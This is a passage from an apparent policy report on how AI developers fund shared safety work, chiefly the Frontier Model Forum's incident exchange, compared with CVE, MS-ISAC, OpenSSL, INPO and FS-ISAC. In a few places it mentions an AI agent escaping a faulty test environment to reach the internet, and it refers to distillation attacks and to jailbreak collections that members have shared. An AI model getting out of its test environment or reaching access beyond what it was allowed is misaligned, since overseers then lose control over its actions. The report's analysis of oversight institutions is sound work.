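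The shared exposure does not remove free riding either. Trout argues that a careless developer keeps the savings from cutting corners while its competitors bear most of the damage to the industry's reputation. The careless developer therefore has less reason to listen to a warning than its competitors have to send one. If several competitors have found the same flaw, each may also wait for another to send the warning.

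He adds a problem that would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good. When developers each judge for themselves whether a powerful model is safe to release, the chance that at least one of them is wrong rises with their number, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. This would give developers a reason to compare notes before a release that does not depend on reputation.

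We can only guess how strong the exposure is. The Hugging Face break-in is a poor test because it fell below even California's threshold for reporting an incident. The argument is most convincing for rare catastrophes and harder to apply to near misses. An engineer who finds that an agent briefly reached the internet cannot easily persuade a finance department that the same flaw at another company might one day cause the whole industry to lose its permission to operate.

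### Attacks from outside and failures at home

Rivals have already shared information against a common competitor. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, published in April 2026, the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, often at far lower cost than building a comparable model from scratch. It is adversarial when done without permission. The companies wanted to detect these attempts, identify who was responsible and stop them.

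OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. An anonymous source said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The developers had not published evidence of how much Chinese progress depended on it.

Distillation attacks have continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes activity from early July 2026 that aimed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop but that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to detect.

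The incentives here are nearly the reverse of those in the two-rival example. A developer that reports an attack appears as a victim, so it loses little reputation, and a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about its next model. It also gains if its rival blocks the attacker, because a cheap copy of the rival's model would compete with its own products. If preparing the report costs 1 million, the lost advantage is close to zero, and the rival's defence saves the reporting developer 2 million in sales, that developer gains about 1 million even if the rival gives nothing in return.

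A report about the developer's own escaped agent offers the developer none of these benefits. The developer was at fault, the logs may contain details of an unreleased model, and the rival's customers might read about the incident. The report could improve public safety much more than catching a copier would, but the developer does not gain financially from that improvement.

The distillation case is therefore weak evidence that rivals would fund an incident channel. The companies also had an existing organisation to use, and the Hindustan Times report does not include what the work cost or who paid for it. The case does show that competing developers can exchange sensitive material when they want to, although, according to the newspaper, uncertainty about what competition law allowed them to share limited the exchange. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane,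 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would make such cooperation legally safer.

### The work that rivals will fund unprompted

Developers are most likely to pay voluntarily for work that protects all of them from outsiders, such as exchanging lists of suspicious accounts and descriptions of new attacks on their models. They may also pay for common rules if they get to write them. The Information reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. It would not require any of them to disclose a failure, and it could give them influence over what others count as safe.

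Safety research follows a similar pattern. Trout points out that developers have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Developers can recover the cost because the method also makes their products more pleasant to use. He suspects that they spend too little on more exploratory safety research, because it has large upfront costs and competitors can easily use the results, though he admits that nobody knows how much of it the field will need.

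Near-miss reports, investigations of a member's own mistakes, and checks on whether members have made repairs are the hardest to fund in this way because each can embarrass the company that pays for it. A coordinating body can make them easier to fund by removing names. If that cut the lost advantage in the example with two rivals from 2 million to 0.5 million, a lone reporter would still lose 1.5 million, but two reporters would gain 2.5 million each. Reporting would be worthwhile even for a lone reporter once it averted more than 1.5 million of shared damage, instead of 3 million. Members would benefit considerably, but only if somebody had already paid for the staff who remove the names.

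An incident channel that relies entirely on its members' willingness to report would therefore probably receive many reports of attacks by outsiders and few of members' own failures. Its operators could check this without revealing anyone's secrets by publishing, each year, the proportion of reports in which the sender was at fault.

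## What AI coordinating bodies receive, and how to judge whether it is too little

The theory predicts that rivals will pay too little for shared safety work, and the accounts of the bodies that do the work might show whether this is happening. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* reports operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. If the Forum's six members paid equal fees in 2025, each paid $500,000. Each member company also has one executive on the six-person board, so the people who decide whether the Forum needs more money work for the companies that would have to provide it.

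The Forum reports its spending only as percentages. It appears to have spent 55% on programmes, 42% on administration and 3% on development (which includes recruiting new members) in 2024, and 61%, 35% and 4% in 2025. The administration share is harder to judge for a coordinating body than for a food bank, because the contracts and secure systems behind an exchange, which are what members pay for, may count as administration.

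The percentages also don't show how much the Forum spends on its information exchange. Its programmes also include expert meetings on biological risks every two months, technical reports on how developers should manage risk, and work on computer security. If the Forum spent all $3 million in 2025, about $1.8 million went to programmes. If a third of that went to the exchange, the $600,000 would pay for three analysts at $200,000 each, fewer than the roughly five needed to keep one on duty around the clock.

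The accounts also leave out what members contribute in kind, including the paid time their engineers and lawyers spend attending meetings and commenting on drafts. If each member gave the equivalent of two full-time employees costing $500,000 a year each, the total would be worth $6 million a year, twice the Forum's revenue. The true figure could be much lower, but the fees alone understate what the companies spend on working together.

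### The surplus in the first year

From July 2023 to June 2024, the Forum received $2.0 million in membership dues and spent $1.03 million, according to a copy of its tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes the tax returns of American non-profits. The surplus was $974,676, or 49% of revenue.

The Forum had less money to spare than it appears, because it counted dues as revenue when members owed them and was still waiting for $500,000 at the end of the year. It had received about $1.5 million and had about $400,000 in the bank, enough for less than five months at that year's average rate of spending.

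It was also the Forum's first year. The executive director started in October 2023 and the first employee joined in March 2024, so for the first three months there was nobody on the payroll, and for the next five there was one person. The return lists what the Forum spent:

| Expense, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of officers and directors | $288,000 | 28% |
| Legal fees | $202,000 | 20% |
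| Advertising | $165,000 | 16% |
| Other salaries | $81,000 | 8% |
| Travel | $74,000 | 7% |
| Information technology | $25,000 | 2% |
| Everything else | $192,000 | 19% |

The Forum spent two and a half times as much on legal fees as on salaries for ordinary staff. Some of that money probably paid for its founding documents, since any new organisation needs lawyers. But the figure is also consistent with the Forum's account of the long legal preparation for its exchange.

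A lack of money was therefore probably not what held the Forum back in its first year. The return is much weaker evidence about the present, because members signed their sharing agreement only in March 2025, about nine months after the period covered by the return, and handling reports should cost more than preparing to receive them. The annual report does not give total spending, so readers cannot calculate whether the surplus continued.

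It is also unclear whether the two documents cover the same year. The Forum's tax return labels the year to June 2024 "FY 2023", while its annual report gives revenue of $2 million for "FY2024". These could be the same year under two names or successive years with the same income, so applying the 42% for administration to the $1.03 million of spending would be unsafe.

### Incident databases and evaluators

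An evaluator's total budget would be a poor guide to what it spends on coordination. METR tests models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a newer non-profit, works on how outsiders could audit AI developers. Most of the cost of such work is probably researchers' time. Only circulating results, agreeing on methods with other testers and helping others reuse a test count as coordination. An evaluator that spent 5% of a $10 million annual budget on these activities would spend $500,000 a year on coordination, less than the guess above for the Forum's exchange.

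The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, are closer to pure coordination, since they mostly classify cases for everyone to use. But even with a generous budget, neither would give developers a confidential way to report near misses.

Funding conditions matter too, because project funders tend not to cover an organization's running costs. The Forum now manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which supports research projects. One project produced a test of 322 questions on practical problems in virology, which developers, regulators and academics can all use. Membership fees are better suited to keeping such a test up to date, because they come in every year and need not be tied to a project.

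### Four tests of "underfunded"

As in the six-member example, a body is underfunded if another dollar would produce more than a dollar of benefit, counting the benefit to everyone. A small budget alone does not show this. People who argue that a body has too little money usually compare its budget with one of four things: what its members earn, what similar bodies receive, the work it could do with more money, or the harm it could prevent.

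**Members' revenue.** A fee of $500,000 is 0.005% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and several of the Forum's members earn far more than that. This shows that they could afford to pay more, but not that the Forum needs more. If a member's revenue doubled, its fee would be half as large a share of revenue, but the Forum would have the same number of reports to read. If the Forum ever has to turn away useful work because it cannot pay another analyst, the reason will be that its members chose not to fund one, not that they lacked the money.

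Siviq finds that the Forum's surplus, as a share of revenue, was larger than those of 97% of the other non-profits it compared. The surplus was that large mostly because the Forum started hiring late, so it is weak evidence that the Forum is unusually well funded. A fairer comparison would use bodies with a similar number of members, a similar volume and sensitivity of reports and, above all, similar tasks. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, for example, sends people to inspect power plants, so it should cost more than an organisation that circulates documents.

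Even a well-matched comparison can't establish the right budget. If the members of every comparable network pay too little, as Olson's theory suggests they will, a body can receive as much as its peers and still be underfunded. A comparison can still show that a network has much less money than one that demonstrably works, which would be worrying.

**Work left undone.** Unfinished work is more direct evidence, provided that lack of money is the reason for it. A costed proposal that the board turned down or a backlog of reports that nobody had time to check would be good evidence. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still had several plans to carry out, including a trial of sharing with other AI companies, further channels between industry and governments, and ways to make its exchange compatible with incident reporting systems. It gave no costs for these plans and did not say they were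 unfinished for lack of money. Each also depends on outsiders agreeing to take part.

The Forum's job advertisements suggest that it is short of people more than money, since organisations don't normally advertise posts they cannot pay for, though the pay could still be too low to attract the right candidates. Looking for undone work can also miss a real shortage of money, because a body that expects $2 million a year will plan $2 million of work and won't advertise for an analyst it never considered hiring.

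**Expected benefit.** Comparing the expected benefit with the cost comes closest to the definition of underfunding, and it is also the hardest to do. Suppose that an exchange costs $3 million a year and that its only benefit is to make one kind of accident less likely. It breaks even at the following reductions in the chance of an accident each year:

| Cost of the accident | Reduction needed in the yearly chance |
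|---|---|
| $30 million | 10 percentage points |
| $300 million | 1 percentage point |
| $3 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $30 billion | 0.01 percentage points |

These figures are arithmetic and not estimates of any real risk. If an accident would cost $3 billion, the exchange pays for itself by preventing one in a thousand years. The same reasoning would support every other use of the $3 million, such as more testing by the developers themselves, so it can't show that a safety budget is too small. The Forum's accounts also contain nothing about how much an exchange reduces the chance of an accident. The calculation covers the whole budget, so to decide whether to raise it to $4 million, the board would need to know what the fourth million would add, which may be much less than the first.

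The answer also depends on whose losses count. In the earlier example of an escaped agent, the company whose server it entered was not a member of any coordinating body. A board that counted only its members' losses could reasonably reject a budget that the public would want it to approve.

### How security experts ranked information sharing

Expert opinion can partly substitute for measurements of this benefit. *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda published in July 2026 by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. In its published lists, "information and incident sharing" ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

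The researchers first interviewed five senior experts, for about an hour each, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop then proposed more and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated how much effort each project would take. Finally, the researchers searched public sources for similar existing efforts.

The category that came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness combines three projects. Its importance rank comes from a proposal that governments share intelligence about threats with AI developers, while its cost-effectiveness rank comes from a proposal to write recommendations on how organisations should share security incidents. The proposal closest to a coordinating body, which is for better information-sharing infrastructure such as an ISAC for AI, came seventh for importance. It scored 0.08 for cost-effectiveness,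 compared with 0.59 for the recommendations.

Writing recommendations is naturally easier than building an organisation, but the low score also reflects the formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" covers organisational complexity and difficulty as well as money. The last term divides the credit equally among the existing efforts and one new one. If three organisations already ran incident channels and all three were failing for lack of money, the formula would divide the score by four. The formula estimates the value of starting another project, so a low score is no evidence that an existing body has enough money.

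The order of the importance list is fragile too. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If one of the 14 people had given a project a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, and fewer than 12 points separate second place from tenth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the sample. The ranking is reasonable evidence that security specialists consider information sharing important, but poor evidence that they consider it more important than, say, hardware that protects a model while it runs, which came fourth.

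Gekker and colleagues write that an exchange needs stable funding, clear expectations about what members contribute, and ways to prevent free riding. They suggest membership fees, and would also consider making access conditional on reporting incidents. They don't estimate what such a body would cost or how short of money existing ones are. They see the main problem as a shortage of institutions and technical systems for timely, protected sharing. They describe the Forum as partial infrastructure, with gaps in who takes part, in its depth on security and in structured day-to-day sharing. Closing those gaps would take money, but more companies would also have to join and existing members would have to share more.

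Some of the authors declare commercial interests in the agenda. Three of the twelve work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks, evaluations and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The company could profit from several of the recommendations, including common specifications for simulated attacks, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

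Information sharing is not among the recommendations that the authors say serve these businesses, so the conflict is less troubling here than it is for the ranking of simulated attacks. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, also gave independent reviewers the disclosures before they began checking for signs of bias. Still, people who work in AI security have a general interest in persuading others to spend more on it.

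### Whether money is the main constraint

A coordinating body that has money could still have too few reports, too few qualified people or too little legal protection. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June, emphasises legal uncertainty. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, said companies need clear guidance on what security information they may exchange under competition and export control law. He also wanted the government to clarify when information that companies volunteer to its agencies could become public.

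Meserole did not ask Congress for money for the Forum. He recommended strengthening existing channels instead of creating new ones, because he thought building on established relationships would be faster. He also wanted channels to focus on information people could act on, so that important warnings would not get lost among technical details.

His silence about money is weak evidence that the Forum has enough. He had said at the start that he would not advocate particular policies, the Forum has a rule against lobbying, and a public complaint about funding would have been a complaint about his own board. He did call for continued investment in cybersecurity tests, so he was willing to say some safety work needs more resources. His preference for existing channels favours the organisation he runs, although that doesn't make it wrong.

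His account of the legal obstacle is more persuasive because other evidence supports it. The Forum spent a fifth of its first-year budget on legal fees, and the Hindustan Times report on distillation described the same uncertainty about competition law. Paying more lawyers would help only up to a point, since a lawyer who thinks an exchange is probably legal cannot promise that a regulator will agree. Official guidance would cost the members nothing and might do more for the exchange than another million dollars in legal fees.

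A shortage of staff is harder to separate from a shortage of money. Gekker and colleagues note that analysing AI incidents may require expertise in both machine learning and computer security, and that few people have it. A coordinating body could offer higher salaries, but it might then recruit analysts from its own members or from a non-profit evaluator, leaving those organisations with fewer people who might find problems to report. Higher pay would increase the total number of qualified people only over several years, as more trained for the work.

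The Forum's information-sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats from outsiders trying to access or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things. A developer's own mistake in setting up a test, like the one that gave Anthropic's models internet access, does not clearly fit any of the three categories. A larger budget would not change the categories. Only the members can do that, and they have the commercial reasons for caution described in the example with two rivals.

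The evidence from the Forum therefore suggests that money was not the tightest constraint, at least up to early 2026. But the constraints affect one another. Removing names encourages reporting but requires paid staff, and companies are more willing to pay for an exchange that already carries useful reports. If the government issued the guidance that Meserole wants and members began to report their own failures, the Forum would need more people to check the reports, and a $3 million budget could quickly become too small.

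## How older safety and security networks were funded

The Frontier Model Forum's accounts cover only its first few years, too short a time to show whether its funding would survive a dispute or a recession. Of the five older networks examined here, three ran into serious trouble over money, and the other two have collected fees from their industries for decades.

### CVE: a common list on one government contract

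When someone finds a security flaw in software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it a number, so that a bank's security team, the software's maker and a government warning can all refer to the same flaw. Software companies and other authorised organisations assign many of the numbers at their own expense. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays MITRE, an American non-profit, to run the programme as a whole.

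That contract ran out on 16 April 2025. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that it was worth $57.8 million, but that total also covers related programmes, so it does not show what CVE costs in a year. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reports that MITRE planned to leave the existing list online but add nothing after that date. A MITRE vice-president warned of damage to national databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. After about a day of alarm, CISA extended the contract by 11 months.

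Members of the programme's board responded by creating the CVE Foundation. eSecurity Planet reported that the non-profit aimed to reduce reliance on a single government sponsor. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own numbering system, and a private company, VulnCheck, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. These were sensible precautions, but if several systems came into wide use, defenders would again have to work out whether two numbers referred to the same flaw.

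CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, averting the immediate danger, and that minutes of a January 2026 board meeting record a promise of "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget but now had a protected place in it. MITRE has refused to show the contract even to the board, which is largely advisory, and one unnamed source called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the money will last or whether it is enough.

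CVE's workload is also rising. According to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and AI models that can find flaws have helped speed up reporting since. If CVE's budget had stayed flat, it would have had 28% as much money per submission in 2025 as in 2020.

Congress has considered writing CISA's role in the CVE programme into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law would make it harder for CISA to drop CVE, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

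The 2025 scare over CVE's funding is better evidence that the funding was fragile than that it was too small. The government had paid for CVE for most of its 26 years, and no one has shown that the amount was inadequate. But no other funder was ready to pay when the renewal went wrong. MITRE could not easily have switched to charging users, because CVE numbers are useless as a common reference if only subscribers can look them up.

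### MS-ISAC: from free membership to fees

The information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that the American government began to encourage in 1998 serve critical industries such as banking and electricity. Some charge fees and others have relied on public money. A member that notices an intrusion sends the technical traces to its ISAC, where analysts compare them with other reports and warn the other members. The warnings carry Traffic Light Protocol colour labels, which show how widely recipients may share them.

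The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. For more than 20 years, federal subsidies let members join for free. In March 2025 the government announced a $10 million cut, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The center's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* says the cut covered ten kinds of work, including threat analysis and help with incidents, and that the center paid for these itself until the rest of the federal support ended on 30 September. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center contributed about $1 million a month in 2025.

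From October, MS-ISAC members had to pay an annual fee based on the size of their budgets. MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day federal funding ended, including every state and territory. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%. Twenty-one states and two territories were still members, and 15 states were also paying for their local governments, which accounted for 2,895 of the remaining members.

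The number of participating states and territories had hardly changed since February. That month, Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) reported that 16 were paying for membership or about to, and that another eight states had bought services only for their own agencies. Many states had already passed their budgets when the fees were introduced, so bad timing may explain some of the losses.

Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Kentucky, which had used the service for years, left because it decided that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Its decision gives some reason to doubt that the network was worth the money, but Kentucky was judging only the value to itself. The theory of public goods predicts that a state will ignore what its own reports are worth to the other 49.

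Departures also make membership more expensive for those who stay. If MS-ISAC had to recover the $10 million cut by charging all members equally, each would pay about $540 a year with 18,574 members and about $1,780 with 5,618. The higher fee might persuade more members to leave. Actual fees vary by budget, and the Center for Internet Security subsidises 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million.

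The center can only partly exclude governments that do not pay, because it publishes finished threat reports about two weeks after members receive them and usually puts security advisories online within 72 hours. A town can wait for the free versions, though a warning about an attack may be worthless after two weeks. The center was also slow to remove governments that had neither paid nor cancelled. It began doing so only in May, and thousands of them remained in June.

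The center's chief executive, John Gilligan, told Cybersecurity Dive that its threat information was as good as ever. He is trying to sell memberships, but the network still collects data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, only slightly fewer than before. The quality of the warnings may therefore have held up much better than the number of places that receive them. The center has fewer staff and relies more on automation. Its *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that requests to produce intelligence jointly with federal agencies have almost stopped.

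Federal rules made the change harder. According to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026), as late as July 2026 state and local governments could spend federal cyber grants on individual services from a membership organisation but not on a fee that bundled several together, because FEMA said it could not judge whether the price was reasonable. The bundled fee pays for the analysts and systems behind all the services. The rule therefore repeated the earlier problem, in which three funders would each pay for a project but not for the office.

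That rule has since changed. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says that the grants can now pay for membership. Senator Mark Warner has proposed spending $50 million a year from 2027 to make the services free again, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. That is about $2,600 a year for each of the 19,000 organisations that he says the network once served. His proposal would also bring back the dependence on Congress that caused the crisis.

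### OpenSSL: software that everyone used and few paid for

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between web browsers and servers. The project that maintains it faced the same financial problem as networks for sharing information, because a bank could use the software whether or not it paid for its upkeep.

In April 2014 Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's money, wrote that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contracts brought in more, though never over $1 million a year. One person worked on the project full-time. Customers paid for features and technical help they needed themselves, and none had much reason to pay a second engineer to review old code.

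Marquess was writing days after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL (CVE-2014-0160). To check that a connection was still alive, a browser could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A volunteer had contributed the code, the project's reviewer had missed the error, and the flaw had been in released versions for two years.

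Within weeks of the accident, the Linux Foundation had set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. Each company could have afforded its share before the accident. The pledges totaled $3.9 million, some of which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

The initiative's successor, the Open Source Security Foundation, began in 2020. In May 2022, a few months after the discovery of a severe flaw in another free program, Log4j, the foundation published a plan to spend about $150 million over two years. Companies initially pledged about $30 million, and the larger commitments again followed an accident.

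Of the five, OpenSSL is the strongest example of underfunding. About half a million websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed. If repairs had cost each only $100, the total would have been $50 million, nearly 13 times the initiative's first pledges. A second full-time reviewer might not have caught the mistake, since well-paid engineers at large companies had also used the software for two years without noticing it. But funding only one full-time developer for software that much of the internet depended on is hard to defend.

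Google contributed to the common fund, but in 2014 it also released BoringSSL, its own version of OpenSSL, and maintained it for its own products. A company that can afford its own version depends less on the shared one and has less reason to keep paying for it.

### INPO: nuclear operators that pay to be inspected

American plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years to grade how well it is run. The owners' chief executives learn one another's grades in private. INPO also accredits training programmes, collects reports of failures and near misses, and circulates the lessons.

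All the companies that operate American nuclear power plants belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and pay dues. Around 2010 its budget was about $100 million a year, or roughly $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then running. An unplanned shutdown can cost a reactor's owner about that much in a single day, so the dues would pay for themselves if INPO's work prevented one lost day per reactor a year. Regulators set many of the owners' prices according to their costs, so those owners could usually pass the dues on to customers.

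INPO has had no funding crisis comparable to those at CVE or MS-ISAC, even though about a dozen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022. An operator that left INPO would have saved a small part of its running costs but alarmed its insurer, its regulator and the other operators. The industry's own insurer has taken INPO's grades into account when setting premiums. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can close a plant, and the other operators know that an accident anywhere could damage them all.

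The regulator's power also supports INPO's influence over its members. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant before, with little effect. After the shutdown it criticised the owner's management again, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was losing money.

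### FS-ISAC: fees that rise with the size of the firm

Financial firms founded their own ISAC, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It now circulates warnings about fraud, malicious software and attacks on payment systems to about 5,000 members, from small credit unions to global banks. Members pay according to their size. In the early 2010s, annual fees ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $50,000 for the largest firms, which was less than the cost of employing one analyst. A large bank could justify that fee by the benefit to itself alone.

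FS-ISAC grew with government help as well as fees. It attracted few members in its early years, and in 2003 the US Treasury bought about $2 million of services from it so that it could modernise its systems and reach smaller firms. In 2014 the council that coordinates America's banking regulators recommended that financial institutions of all sizes take part. Membership was still voluntary, whereas American brokers must join FINRA, their industry-run regulator, but a bank that ignored the recommendation might have had to explain why to an examiner.

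Banks also had good incentives to share information. Criminals who succeed against one bank often try the same method on the next, so a warning can be useful within hours. A bank that reports an attack is usually reporting a crime against itself. INPO has the harder task of getting companies to pay an outsider to examine their mistakes, but it had much stronger outside pressure behind it.

An ISAC funded by fees still depends on Congress, because a 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Without that protection, even a well-funded network could receive fewer reports. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law lapsed during a government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and that Congress's latest extension lasts only into early December. Industry associations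 warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearing house that works with companies and government agencies to find and repair vulnerabilities.

### What the stable networks had in common

The table compares the five cases on the features most likely to affect their funding. Several entries are judgements, and someone else might reasonably call FS-ISAC's regulatory pressure weak or MS-ISAC's moderate.

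| | Who pays | Can it exclude non-payers? | Does one member's accident harm the others? | Pressure from a regulator or insurer | One dominant funder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | US government | No | Little | None to pay | Yes |
| MS-ISAC | US government until 2025, then thousands of governments | Mostly, sometimes by delay | Somewhat | Weak | Until 2025 |
| OpenSSL before Heartbleed | Contract customers and a few donors | No | Little, though one flaw can harm all users | None | No |
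| INPO | All American nuclear operators | Yes | Severely | Strong | No |
| FS-ISAC | Thousands of financial firms | Mostly | Somewhat | Moderate | No |

The number of payers does not predict whether funding is stable. INPO has relatively few payers and FS-ISAC has thousands, yet both have lasted. OpenSSL had a huge number of users who could have paid, but almost none did.

CVE and MS-ISAC fell into sudden crisis because each depended on one funder. OpenSSL was also short of money, though it had no dominant funder. INPO and FS-ISAC can both exclude organizations that don't pay, which helps keep them funded. MS-ISAC could also withhold most of its services from non-payers, but it still lost 70% of its members.

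Outside pressure matches the outcomes most closely. Regulators and insurers made membership more attractive to nuclear operators and, to a lesser extent, to banks. Some insurers also consider ISAC membership when they cover local governments, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but this did not keep most of those governments in MS-ISAC. Shared exposure probably also works through outside pressure, because a bad accident makes regulators stricter with everyone, which gives each operator a reason to support the body that helps prevent accidents.

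The payers' wealth may matter as much as any of these features. A bank or electric utility can pay for a useful service at short notice, while a town may have to cut another service, such as rubbish collection, to do so. MS-ISAC also had to replace a free service with fees in a few months, whereas FS-ISAC charged from the beginning and had years to find members. If MS-ISAC had served banks, or had been given three years to introduce fees, it might have kept far more of its members even without a regulator's backing.

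Five cases are too few to settle which explanation is right. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each network had each feature. Any given feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the split between stable and fragile funding, and the chance that at least one of the five features matched would be about 15%. The risk of being misled is higher here because the outcomes were known before anyone judged how strong the pressures were.

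These cases also can't show how often shared safety work runs short of money. CVE and OpenSSL are famous partly because they nearly failed or did fail, and people study INPO because it seems to have succeeded. A list like this would leave out a small ISAC that closed quietly, or one that has paid its bills for 20 years without attracting attention. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to track the yearly income, staff and workload of every ISAC founded since 1998.

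### How AI developers compare

Frontier AI developers have several of the advantages that INPO and FS-ISAC had. There are few of them, they can afford the fees, and they can exclude non-members from their private exchange. The Frontier Model Forum has no government sponsor whose departure could suddenly close it. Losing a member would still affect it much more than losing one large bank would affect FS-ISAC. If its six members pay equal fees, each provides 17% of the dues.

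The developers are under no comparable pressure to belong to the Forum. No regulator has made membership a condition of releasing a model, and an AI developer can buy insurance without an INPO-style grade from its peers. Trout argues that insurance would best improve safety through a specialised insurer that covered only catastrophic risks and was ideally owned by the developers it insured. It could refuse cover to companies that ignored its safety requirements. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments require the insurance.

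AI developers can still only guess how much one developer's accident would hurt the rest, whereas nuclear operators had Three Mile Island to learn from. AI developers also compete for customers, which the founders of INPO seldom did, so a rival's sales team could use a developer's confidential grade if it leaked.

The older cases therefore suggest that some kinds of AI safety work are easier to fund than others. A members-only exchange of warnings about outside attackers resembles FS-ISAC, and modest fees might support it for years. Published definitions and tests resemble CVE and OpenSSL in that anyone can use them without paying, so their upkeep needs more than one committed funder. An office that examines developers' own failures most resembles INPO, and in none of the five cases did companies pay for that kind of scrutiny without a strong regulator backing it.

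## Membership fees and industry-run bodies

A membership fee is a payment an organisation agrees to make as a condition of belonging to a network. Developers can set up fees without waiting for a law or a government budget, but they have to agree on who may join, how much each member pays, who votes and what happens when a member leaves.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in September 2024, lists the conditions for joining. An applicant must show the expertise and resources to develop frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) or to deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of these models and publish its guidelines for managing them. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also take part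 in the Forum's workshops and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as "frontier" for membership if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company some months behind the leaders can qualify. A start-up that builds agents on other companies' models probably cannot, although its agents could escape from a faulty test environment as easily as a member's.

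The three-year minimum term may no longer apply. The Frontier Model Forum restated its membership criteria in December 2025 and asked only for "clear intentions to contribute", though this one-line summary may have left out the minimum. If the rule bound the four founding members from 2023, their minimum terms ended in 2026. A long commitment lets a coordinating body hire permanent staff, but if every commitment ends in the same year, all the members can threaten to leave at once. Staggering the terms so that two of the six members came up for renewal each year would be safer.

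The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations. Companies can usually deduct their dues as a business expense, but individuals cannot deduct gifts to it as charitable donations, so it is suited to raising money from firms. Most of the companies' representatives on its board work in policy or public affairs. Its membership page and annual report do not give the fee formula, the voting rules or the terms for leaving.

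### Three ways to divide a $30 million budget

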